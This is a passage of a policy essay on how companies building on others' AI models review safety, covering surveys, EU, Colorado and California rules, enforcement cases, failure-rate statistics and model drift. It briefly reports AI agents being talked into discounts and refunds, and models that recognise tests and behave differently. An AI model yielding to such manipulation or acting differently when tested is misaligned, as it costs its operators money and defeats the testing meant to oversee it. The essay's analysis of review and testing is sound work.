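This is an easy way to begin, because a reviewer already gets the form before launch. The pharmacy's reviewer could ask which model the assistant uses and whether the provider keeps customers' questions. But the answers wouldn't have revealed that the assistant overlooks an overdose when the same message mentions wine, because the product team didn't know that until it ran the tests.

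The 77% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. A company could count as "working on" AI governance if it had held one meeting about a policy. The IAPP's survey had more than 670 respondents and, like ISACA's, probably reached few companies without governance staff. Its breakdown by size implies that fewer than half of organisations with under 100 employees were working on AI governance, compared with more than nine in ten of those with over 80,000. The IAPP's partner on the report, Credo AI, sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in a high figure.

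Two companies in the report describe developed processes. Mastercard screens its AI projects and sends those that may be high-risk to a council of senior managers co-chaired by the chief privacy officer. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, trains selected employees in each department to help colleagues submit AI impact assessments. Any TELUS employee can join a team that tries to break AI tools before release. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither includes the number of projects the company has stopped.

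The IAPP surveyed these organisations in the spring of 2024, before most companies had AI agents, and it doesn't seem to have published a new edition in 2026. Among its more recent reports on related subjects, *RegTech Report 2026* (Jones, 2026) found that software for managing compliance with digital laws had become widespread. But *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) says that organisations are giving governance a lower priority, and that professionals count insufficient budgets among their main risks. If ISACA is right that the typical privacy team has lost more than a third of its staff in a year, fewer people are now doing both the privacy reviews and the AI reviews.

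### How many of the five signs are present?

| Sign of a routine | Where it is present | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic start | Mastercard screens AI projects, and GovTech's platform is meant to connect to the release process | Teams that test when somebody thinks of it |
| Standard questions | Privacy forms with added AI questions | Tests of the product's answers, which most teams invent for themselves |
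| Named reviewer | 39% of organisations in the IAPP's survey had a committee that dealt with AI | Many small companies |
| Power to delay or change a release | TELUS says it won't release a tool until testing proves it safe | Teams that launch with known faults |
| Written record | Assessments at larger companies | Most product teams: six of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 practitioners described documenting their methods |

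Having a committee shows only that somebody has the job of looking at AI, and the committee may never see a particular product. Gu, who is in charge of information security in China for the consumer health company Haleon, writes in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that AI tends to enter a company through an ordinary business request, such as a legal team that wants to review contracts faster. If nobody recognises the request as an AI project that needs a review, the committee won't hear about it.

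The power to delay a release is the weakest sign, as it was for privacy. An organisation needs a limit before it can say that a product has failed. In the IAPP's survey, 61% of respondents said a lack of concrete measures made it hard to report on AI governance. Without a limit, the tester at the pharmacy chain would have had to argue that 97.6% was too low.

Model updates are a particular problem for reviews that start automatically, because the company may not be releasing anything that would trigger one. Goh and colleagues recommend testing again at regular intervals after launch. A practitioner who worked on a medical product told van der Maden and colleagues that his team used its informal checks as a guide when the next model came out.

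## What pushes these companies to review safety?

The pharmacy chain tested its assistant because its own staff worried about overdoses. In December 2026, no AI law in the EU, Colorado or California would have required those tests. Lawmakers and regulators in all three places drafted duties for companies that use AI, then postponed or narrowed them. Most of the pressure to review safety now comes from privacy law, a few legal cases and the terms other companies set.

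### The EU postponed its main duties

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone programs for purposes that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for products. Nine days before the first date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. This regulation is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, and it became law while the GDPR part was still under negotiation.

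The medicine assistant isn't on the list of stand-alone uses, although it could count as a medical device if the chain intends it to guide treatment. The chain's personnel department is more likely to come under the Act. Suppose it buys a finished program that ranks job applicants. The chain is then a "deployer" in the Act's narrower sense. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the European Commission's help site, sets out what it will have to do:

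- follow the supplier's instructions for use;
- have trained people oversee the program, with the authority to do so properly;
- monitor it, and if it seems to present a risk, stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants, affected workers and workers' representatives about it.

Article 26 doesn't require a test before first use, because the Act makes testing the supplier's job. If the chain builds its own ranking program on a language model, it becomes a "provider" and has to test the program and manage its risks itself. Many companies that build on AI models would be in that position, so the delay to the provider's duties matters more to them than the delay to Article 26.

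A few deployers will also have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also send the results to the authorities, whereas a company can normally keep a DPIA to itself. But Article 27 doesn't specify a result that should stop the project. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) argues that the article sets only a minimum, so national authorities may examine public-sector systems more strictly.

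Some parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, companies that offer chatbots have had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Companies must also take measures to develop their staff's "AI literacy", but since the July regulation they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. Enforcement can begin once each country has set up its supervising authority, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a law blog.

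A new ban comes much closer to requiring a safety review. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may offer an AI system in the EU that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers ordinary products if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A company that builds a photo editor on another firm's image model therefore has to find out whether users can make such images with it, which it can hardly do without testing the product.

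For the medicine assistant, the strongest legal push in the EU is still the GDPR. Customers' questions reveal information about their health, and a large chain would collect many of them, so it almost certainly needs a DPIA before launch. That assessment covers risks to people's rights and freedoms, not only data leaks. But the standard questions are about where the data goes, and a team could answer them all without asking the assistant about forty tablets.

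### Colorado replaced assessments with explanations

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have required companies that used high-risk AI to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. The governor had doubts about its complexity when he signed it, industry lobbied hard against it, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

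From 1 January 2027, a company must tell people when it uses an automated system that materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job, a loan or insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system, and may not simply defer to it.

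These rights help people after a decision, while an impact assessment might have prevented a bad one. They could still lead to some review. A lender that has to explain hundreds of refusals will learn a good deal about its system, and if human reviewers reverse a third of them, someone should investigate why. But the new law doesn't require the lender to look for that pattern, or to review the system before launch.

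Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. The law excludes chatbots that only provide information and exempts most health businesses that federal privacy law covers, so the medicine assistant is probably exempt on both grounds.

The repeal did not end impact assessments in Colorado, because the state's privacy law requires them for high-risk uses of personal data. A company that uses personal data to score applicants may still have to write one under that law.

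### California reaches AI through privacy law

California's privacy agency has done more than Colorado to make companies assess automated decisions in advance. Since January 2026, its rules have required companies to assess new high-risk uses of personal data, and companies have until the end of 2027 to assess high-risk uses that began before then. These include selling personal data, using sensitive data, and letting a machine make a "significant decision" about someone's work, credit, housing, education or health care (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*).

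If the food-delivery company wants to build a system on a language model to assign orders to the couriers it employs in California and set their pay for each order, it must first write an assessment. The assessment must state the system's specific purpose, the minimum personal data needed for that purpose, how the system reaches its results, and the safeguards. Someone with a say in whether the project goes ahead must approve it. The stated aim of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits.

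The company must update the assessment within 45 days of any material change that increases the risk. If the model provider releases a new version and couriers in some districts start to earn less, the company would have to update its assessment. This is one of the few rules that could require a review after a model update, although the new version could run for six weeks before the review was due.

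In the assessment, the company must identify the possible harms and benefits, but it doesn't have to include them in the report that the agency can demand. An inspector could therefore read a list of safeguards without learning which harms the company had in mind. The agency also won't see most reports. By April 2028 companies must tell it how many assessments they have made and for which kinds of use, and an executive must attest that this information is true. An earlier draft of the rules would have required companies to submit shortened assessments.

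From 1 January 2027, companies that let machines make significant decisions must also notify the people affected, explain the decisions on request and in many cases let people opt out, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The agency's early drafts went much further, covering "artificial intelligence" by name and any technology that substantially helped a person to decide. Technology companies and Governor Gavin Newsom lobbied against the drafts, as the IAPP reported, and the agency removed the references to AI. The final rules cover only systems that replace or nearly replace human judgement. The agency estimated that narrowing the rules cut their ten-year cost to businesses from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated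 Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

The delivery company could avoid the new duties by having a dispatcher make the decisions. She would have to understand the system's suggestions, weigh them against other information and have the power to change them. A dispatcher who clicks "approve" 300 times an hour would hardly qualify. If the company pays for one who does review the suggestions this way, the rule has led to human oversight even though it no longer applies.

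A business that offers a decision system trained on personal data must give its customers the facts they need for their own assessments. Francis and Gluck point out that the rules leave unclear whether this requirement covers a general-purpose model that a customer turns into a decision system. If it does, model providers would have to give the delivery company far more information than a public description of the model.

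The agency has also begun auditing companies. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit* reports that the agency's first audits of a whole sector will look at how transport, delivery and other gig platforms handle customers' and workers' data.

Two other new state laws on AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put their main duties on large developers of the most powerful models, so those duties don't apply to the pharmacy chain or the delivery company.

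| Rule | Applies from | Assessment before use? | What the authorities see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | May 2018 | Yes, for high-risk uses of personal data | The DPIA, if they ask or a high risk remains |
| California's risk assessments | January 2026 | Yes, for listed uses of personal data | Yearly counts, and reports on request |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 2027 | No | Records, if the attorney general investigates |
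| AI Act, Article 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Reports of risks and serious incidents |
| AI Act, Article 27 | December 2027 | Yes, for a few deployers | The results of every assessment |

### What the cases have cost

Companies that use AI are also subject to older laws on deception, negligence and discrimination. The case most like the privacy orders is the FTC's against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had searched an 11-year-old girl because of one.

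In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It had to delete the images and any models made from them. If it later introduced another automated biometric security system, it would have to assess the risks in writing first and test the system at least once a year. Rite Aid paid no fine because it was already bankrupt. It closed its last stores in October 2025.

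In the best-known chatbot case, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in 2022, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow that. When he complained to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

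In two American cases from 2025, authorities alleged that companies had failed to test their AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 under an FTC order after the agency alleged that the company never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Earnest, a student lender, paid Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that the company failed to test its AI lending models for unfair results. The settlement also required written procedures and regular testing. Earnest's models scored loan applications and did not generate text, but the same complaint could apply to a company that ranks applicants with a language model.

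The FTC has also retreated. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing assistant it had accused of helping users write fake reviews, on the grounds that the order burdened AI innovation. Lawyers at other companies would probably conclude that the risk of federal enforcement had fallen.

None of these cases has put as much pressure on other companies as the Facebook settlement did. The two American payments total about $2.7 million, against Facebook's $5 billion. The Air Canada ruling is clear and memorable, and lawyers can use it to show any company that it is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. But the C$812 Air Canada had to pay is much less than the cost of 2,000 test answers and a pharmacist to mark 200 of them. A company that thinks only about refunds could sensibly skip the tests. The pharmacy chain has more reason to worry, since a customer who follows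 bad advice about tablets could die.

Companies may be more likely to notice the FTC's AI cases than they were to notice its early privacy cases, because the privacy officers who follow the FTC's actions against other firms often work on AI governance too. Companies without a privacy officer will probably miss the Rite Aid order, as they missed the privacy orders.

### Pressure from other companies

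The pharmacy chain can't use a model without accepting the provider's rules. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to offer tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy sets similar conditions for consumer products in high-risk areas such as health care, including review by a qualified person. The chain's head pharmacist approved the assistant, but she doesn't read each answer before the customer does. The provider decides whether that is enough involvement, though it may never ask the chain about it.

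According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), many providers "already claim to monitor" what companies do with their models. A provider that receives all the assistant's messages could notice somebody asking about chemical weapons. But it can't tell from the messages whether a pharmacist helped to write the instructions, so it has to trust the chain on the condition that matters most for this product.

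Default filters work without relying on anyone's assurances. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, screens requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a company using it needs Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off completely. The filters wouldn't catch a wrong dose, and they can also block a message from a customer who has taken forty tablets. The app then receives an error instead of an answer, and unless the chain has planned for that, the customer might see "Something went wrong" when she needs an emergency number.

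App stores have added rules about AI, mostly covering privacy and content. Since November 2025, Apple has told developers to disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI and to get the user's permission first. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. A store's reviewer can quickly check that the permission screen and the reporting button exist, but neither rule requires anyone to test the AI's answers.

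Customers ask for more. A hospital that wants to offer the chain's assistant to its patients could add questions about AI to its security questionnaire, such as which model the product uses and how the chain tests it. The chain can answer many of them with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023 and is the AI counterpart of the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. Here too, the auditor checks the company's procedures, not whether the assistant gives good advice. To judge the advice, the hospital would do better to ask for the test questions and results.

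Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay for the harm. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion doesn't require a review, but a company that notices it must choose between bearing the risk itself and buying separate cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. It assesses the model before agreeing to insure it. If enough customers demanded that kind of policy, testing could become a condition of doing business.

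| Source of pressure | What somebody checks | What the company only promises |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Some forbidden requests | That a professional is involved |
| Default filters | Each message, for a few kinds of content | That the app handles a blocked message well |
| App stores | The permission screen and reporting button | That the answers are safe |
| Questionnaire | Whatever the customer pays to audit | Nearly everything else |
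| ISO/IEC 42001 | That the company has procedures and follows them | That the procedures make the product safe |
| Specialist insurance | The model's performance, at some insurers | How the company will use the product |

### Should the law bind deployers directly?

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, advise governments to start elsewhere. They write about "downstream developers", companies that modify another firm's model, such as by training it further, rewriting its instructions or connecting it to tools. The medicine assistant's developer would count, but a hospital that uses a finished assistant without modifying it would not.

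Williams and colleagues worry mainly about the number of companies. The organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. No regulator could inspect them all. Small firms might leave the market, or ignore the rules because they didn't expect to be caught. If thousands of companies suddenly had to write detailed safety arguments, there might be too few experts to write them well. Companies that modify a model may also know too little about it to see what they have broken. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, further training on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

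So they recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and legal duties for the model's original developer, who would have to consider how customers might change it. They also recommend that governments watch for harm and add duties for particular companies if it appears. Under their sketch, a company would have to register and show that its version was acceptably safe only if it had modified an already regulated model and either had knowingly and significantly weakened the safeguards or had other reason to think the risk might be unacceptable.

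The pharmacy chain would probably owe nothing under this test. Williams and colleagues focus mostly on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and for those it makes sense to concentrate on the few companies that build the most powerful models. The argument is weaker for everyday harm. The assistant missed dangerous combinations because the chain's own software looked up only one leaflet, and the model provider could not have predicted or fixed that.

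Their plan to wait for evidence also has a problem, which they partly acknowledge. They found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" and suggest this may be because the cause is hard to prove. If so, a government that waits for proof may wait a long time, however much harm occurs. They mention light duties, such as registration and documentation, as a way for regulators to learn more. A duty to report incidents would help most and would burden a careful company very little.

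The EU's high-risk duties are already law, and the argument is over its decision to delay them. The EU justified the delay by noting that the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their authorities. Without standards, a company can't be sure which tests will satisfy the law, and it might pay for testing twice. Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the changes, and they have a strong point about systems already in use. The duties won't apply to a system introduced before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies even when a customer buys an unchanged program in 2029. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell their applicant-ranking programs before December 2027 and then avoid improving them much. Public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, but private companies can keep it indefinitely.

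The missing standards also justify only part of the delay. A company needs standards to decide whether a program is accurate enough to sell, but not to tell applicants that a program is ranking them, keep the logs for six months, or stop using a program that appears to be harming people. The EU could have kept the August 2026 date for those duties.

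## Which privacy mechanisms fit AI safety, and which do not?

Forms, specialist roles, tools, platform requirements and enforcement brought privacy review into software teams. Each worked under certain conditions, and companies that build on another company's AI model meet some of those conditions much better than the rest. The main difficulty is that a privacy reviewer can trace where data goes, while a safety reviewer has to sample the product's behaviour.

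### The delivery company's second review

Suppose the food-delivery company wants a chatbot to answer customers before its support staff do. It pays a model provider for access to a model, connects the model to its order records and restaurant menus, and lets the chatbot issue refunds. It expects 20,000 conversations a month.

The privacy reviewer works as she did on the "near you" list. An engineer traces one message through the code and finds that it goes to the model provider and to a log that support staff can search. The code will almost certainly send the next message to the same two places, so the reviewer can learn a lot from a single example.

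The safety reviewer is most worried about a customer with a peanut allergy who asks whether a dish is safe. The menus list allergens, and the company has instructed the model to check them, but nobody can tell from the code whether it always will. The chatbot might answer "Does the satay contain peanuts?" correctly every time, then miss the allergy when a customer mentions it halfway through a complaint about a late order. The reviewer can only find out by trying many conversations.

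### What 300 clean conversations prove

Suppose the team runs 300 independent test conversations that resemble real ones, and the chatbot gives no dangerous answer. If it fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The reviewer looks for the failure rate at which 300 clean tests would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

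The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because a clean result would be less than 5% likely at any higher rate. With 20,000 similar conversations a month, a 1% rate would mean about 200 failures, but the test results are also consistent with zero.

When a system passes every test, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for counting matching records in large datasets, applies the same reasoning with a 10% chance of error instead of 5%, which changes the 3 to 2.3. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 test runs of a model typically show no failures, but that a count of zero doesn't establish the failure rate.

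| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Possible failures in 20,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

Reviewing 30,000 conversations at two minutes each would take a person 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. A language model could judge them faster, but someone would have to check its judgments. If one of the 300 tests fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the team needs new conversations, because it designed the fix to pass the old ones.

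The company can save most of this work if it knows which conversations could lead to dangerous answers. Suppose 2% of conversations, or 400 a month, involve an allergy. If the team runs all 300 tests on allergy conversations and finds no failure, the bound is 1% of 400, or four dangerous answers a month. It would need about 15,000 tests drawn from all conversations to reach the same bound. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates this approach. Its method uses a small number of tests to predict which inputs a model tends to get wrong, tests those more heavily, and corrects the final estimate for the uneven sampling.

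Targeted tests can't find dangers that nobody thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that ecologists could use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. Suppose the company has read 500 conversations and found nine kinds of failure, five of them exactly once. The classic estimate is 5 ÷ 500, so the next conversation has about a 1% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

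A tester who recalculates this figure after every batch and stops when it looks low has many chances to get a low result by luck. The bound that Li and colleagues propose stays valid no matter when she stops. They also adapt it for test questions that differ from real use and for AI judges that make mistakes. They tested it on records of AI coding agents, so its value for a support chatbot is still unproven.

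### Rehearsing with real conversations

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI approached this problem. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model counted the bad replies. After release, the researchers measured the actual rates of bad replies.

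The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed substantially, the rehearsal predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall. The worst forecast, for one kind of cheating, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

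The delivery company has years of chats between customers and human support staff, so it could test its chatbot on them in the same way. Models sometimes recognise an artificial test and behave differently, which is less likely with real messages. But customers wrote those messages to get help with an order, so testing a chatbot on them is a new use of personal data, and the safety test may need a privacy review.

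### Forms and specialists

A privacy form worked when somebody at the company could find out the answer. The team that wrongly wrote "nobody outside the company" could have found the right answer in the code. A company can also find out the answers to some questions about the chatbot, such as which model it uses, what it can do without a person's approval, and who can switch it off. A form suits those questions and also gives the review a starting point.

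A team has to run tests to estimate how often an AI model gives dangerous allergy advice, and even tests give only a range. A safety form therefore needs fields that privacy forms lack: how many conversations the team tested, how it chose them, how many failed, what failure limit it set beforehand, and which version of the model it used. Without these fields, the team will probably conclude that the risk is low and write that on the form.

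Specialists carried privacy practices from one product to the next because the same few ideas, such as collecting less data and deleting it sooner, apply to both a bank and a dating app. Methods for testing a chatbot also carry over, but knowledge of what counts as a bad answer often doesn't. To test its chatbot, a food delivery company needs someone who understands food allergies and someone who knows how people cheat to get refunds.

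The company also has to decide what its chatbot should do with messages that have nothing to do with food. Goh and colleagues mention that a company might want its refund chatbot to decline any conversation about self-harm because of liability, even if the model's reply would have been kind and safe. A support manager might reasonably prefer to pass the conversation to a person. A testing specialist can measure either policy but can't decide which one the company should adopt.

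*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. The delivery company roughly fits that description. It probably employs people who know about allergens and fraud, but perhaps nobody who can design a test. Privacy teams, by contrast, knew the rules but had to learn about the products.

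### Tools work better on actions than on words

Software took over parts of privacy work where someone could write an exact rule, such as "location data may not go to the analytics supplier", and the company controlled the code it applied to. Nobody can write a rule that exact for whether a chatbot gives good allergy advice. But the company does control what the chatbot can do, and that control matters more as companies move from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

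In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, recount that Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Models have improved since, but customers' tricks will improve too, because anyone who finds a way to talk the delivery company's chatbot into a refund can use it again.

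The company can write its payment code so that the chatbot can't refund more than the price of the order, or more than €30 without a person's approval. The limit holds whatever the customer types, just as rounding locations on the phone protected customers whatever happened on the server.

The company could handle allergies in a similar way. When a message mentions an allergy, the app could show the restaurant's own allergen list instead of the model's answer. The company would still have to test whether the app recognises such messages, but that is a much narrower test than checking everything the model might say about food. The safety review would then have changed the design, just as the privacy review led the team to give up its location predictions.

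### Platforms that change the product

Platform requirements helped privacy most when the platform could stop the behaviour itself. Apple could withhold the advertising ID, for example, but nobody had to check apps' privacy labels, and many were wrong. A model provider is in some ways better placed than an app store, because every message passes through its servers and it can end a customer's access. But it has no way to check facts outside those messages, such as whether a particular restaurant's satay contains peanuts.

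The provider can also change the product after the deployer has tested it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of models that companies buy as a service, uses "version drift" for cases where the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently, for example with new safety filters or default settings. It uses "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces or removes the model. The deployer may have no part in either decision.

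Companies can plan for product drift. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire models 12 to 18 months after general release, and a company should treat switching to a new one as a full release of its own product. In *Model deprecations*, a help page, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and advises them to test the replacement well before then. The delivery company can therefore schedule a safety review as soon as the notice arrives.

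Version drift may come without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which several Claude models attempted the same programming tasks. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper attributes this to unannounced changes in the provider's infrastructure, which may be right, but a model's answers vary anyway, so a single failure could be chance.

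The delivery company could run the same 300 conversations every night to tell chance variation from drift. A rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would take several nights to detect, because average failures would go from 0.3 to 1.5 a night. The company would still need to add new conversations occasionally, or the team would gradually tune the chatbot to the old ones.

Drift can also make a product's records inaccurate. The privacy record for the "near you" list stays accurate until somebody changes the feature or its surroundings, but the chatbot's safety record can go out of date without anyone at the company changing anything. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

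### Enforcement needs evidence

Privacy regulators could act on lasting evidence, such as a false promise on a website, a missing impact assessment or a database of records that should not exist. The evidence against a chatbot is usually a conversation, which a privacy reviewer would want to delete after a month. If the company deletes it, a customer who became ill may be unable to prove what the chatbot told her. The company could delete most conversations on schedule but keep any that mention illness, injury or a complaint.

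Some of the people a chatbot harms never talk to it. Suppose a customer falsely claims that her food order never arrived. The chatbot refunds her and records that the courier lost it, and after three such records the company stops giving him work. He never saw the conversation, and the customer won't complain. The chatbot will also pass tests that check only whether it was polite and accurate about the refund policy.

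Privacy has a precedent for this, because Facebook apps also collected data about users' friends who had never installed them. The delivery company could look for the harm by comparing how often the chatbot blames couriers with how often human staff did.

Enforcement also needs a standard. A regulator could say that Facebook should not have shared friends' data at all, but no chatbot will be right every time. A regulator or court would have to decide how many dangerous answers in 20,000 are too many, or whether the company took reasonable care to find them. Older laws on deception and negligence already apply to chatbot companies, but a regulator can hardly judge a failure rate that nobody has measured.

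### Who should do which part?

The delivery company answers to its customers for a model it didn't train and can't inspect. Singapore took this approach in the framework for AI agents that MDDI, its digital ministry, announced in January 2026. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even if another company developed them. This is simple for customers, who know whom to blame, but the company can't fix every problem it has to answer for.

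Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which knowledge, control and responsibility are so spread out that nobody sees the whole risk. The model provider can't foresee dangers that arise only when somebody connects the model to particular tools. The companies that make those tools, such as the delivery company's payment supplier, mostly fall outside the AI Act's main categories. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in products built on language models, adds a group that the law often overlooks, the integrators who write the instructions and connect the documents and tools. If the delivery company hires a software agency as its integrator, the agency also knows things that the others don't.

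Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, offer a sensible rule for dividing the work. An organisation should take on the risk tasks for which it has the information and ability to act, or substantially more of them than others in the chain. They wrote it mainly for developers of large models, but it also works for the chatbot:

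| Task | Who is better placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from explaining how to make weapons | Model provider | One fix protects every company's customers |
| Give warning before the model changes | Model provider | Nobody else knows in advance |
| Notice a new trick that works on many chatbots | Model provider | It can see messages from many companies |
| Test allergy answers | Delivery company | It has the menus and knows what customers ask |
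| Limit refunds | Delivery company | It controls the payment code |
| Test again after a change | Delivery company | It has the test conversations and the limits |

The rule works less well for failures between the two companies. Suppose a customer mentions her allergy and then asks for a recommendation twenty messages later. The provider may expect the app to remind the model about the allergy, while the app's developers expect the model to remember it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that unclear boundaries between a model and the system around it lead to misplaced duties, duplicated work and gaps in enforcement. The delivery company should test this case even if it believes the provider is responsible, because its own customer would be hurt.

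Deployers could do more if providers had to tell them more. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the amendments the EU made to its AI Act in June 2026 help some of them. If a company adapts an AI system for a high-risk use, the original provider must supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But the provider escapes these duties if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk uses, which it can easily do in a contract. The delivery company's support chatbot isn't high-risk, so the company could only ask its provider for this information and access.

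A company that tests its own product may also let the provider do less. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their method could shift the burden of evaluation away from the developers of the most advanced models, and say that it should add to those developers' tests. Relying only on the provider would also be a mistake. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that a provider's duties can't replace the deployer's authority over particular actions. It distinguishes who may release a dangerous capability, who may authorise a particular action, and what proof must remain afterwards. For a €200 refund, the delivery company has to settle the last two by naming a manager who can approve it and keeping a log.

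### Security review spread by another route

Security may be a closer precedent for AI safety than privacy. In 2001, researchers found a major flaw in Windows XP a few months after its release. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo making "trustworthy computing" the company's highest priority. According to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014), growing dissatisfaction with the security of Microsoft's products prompted the memo, while Microsoft attributes it to the spread of malicious software that attacked home computers. Neither account mentions an order from a regulator.

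Microsoft first trained the staff who worked on Windows Server 2003 and had them search the nearly finished product for flaws. In July 2004 it launched a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, as Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* recounts. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe how it worked:

1. The process was becoming mandatory for software that handled personal data, that organisations would use, or that would connect to a network.
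2. At the planning stage, the central security team gave each product team an adviser, known as a "security buddy".
3. The product team listed possible threats, scanned and reviewed its code, and ran "fuzz" tests, which feed a program malformed input to see whether it breaks.
4. Two to six months before the software was finished, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. It began with a questionnaire and an interview, and the reviewers checked again any bugs that the product team had dismissed as harmless.

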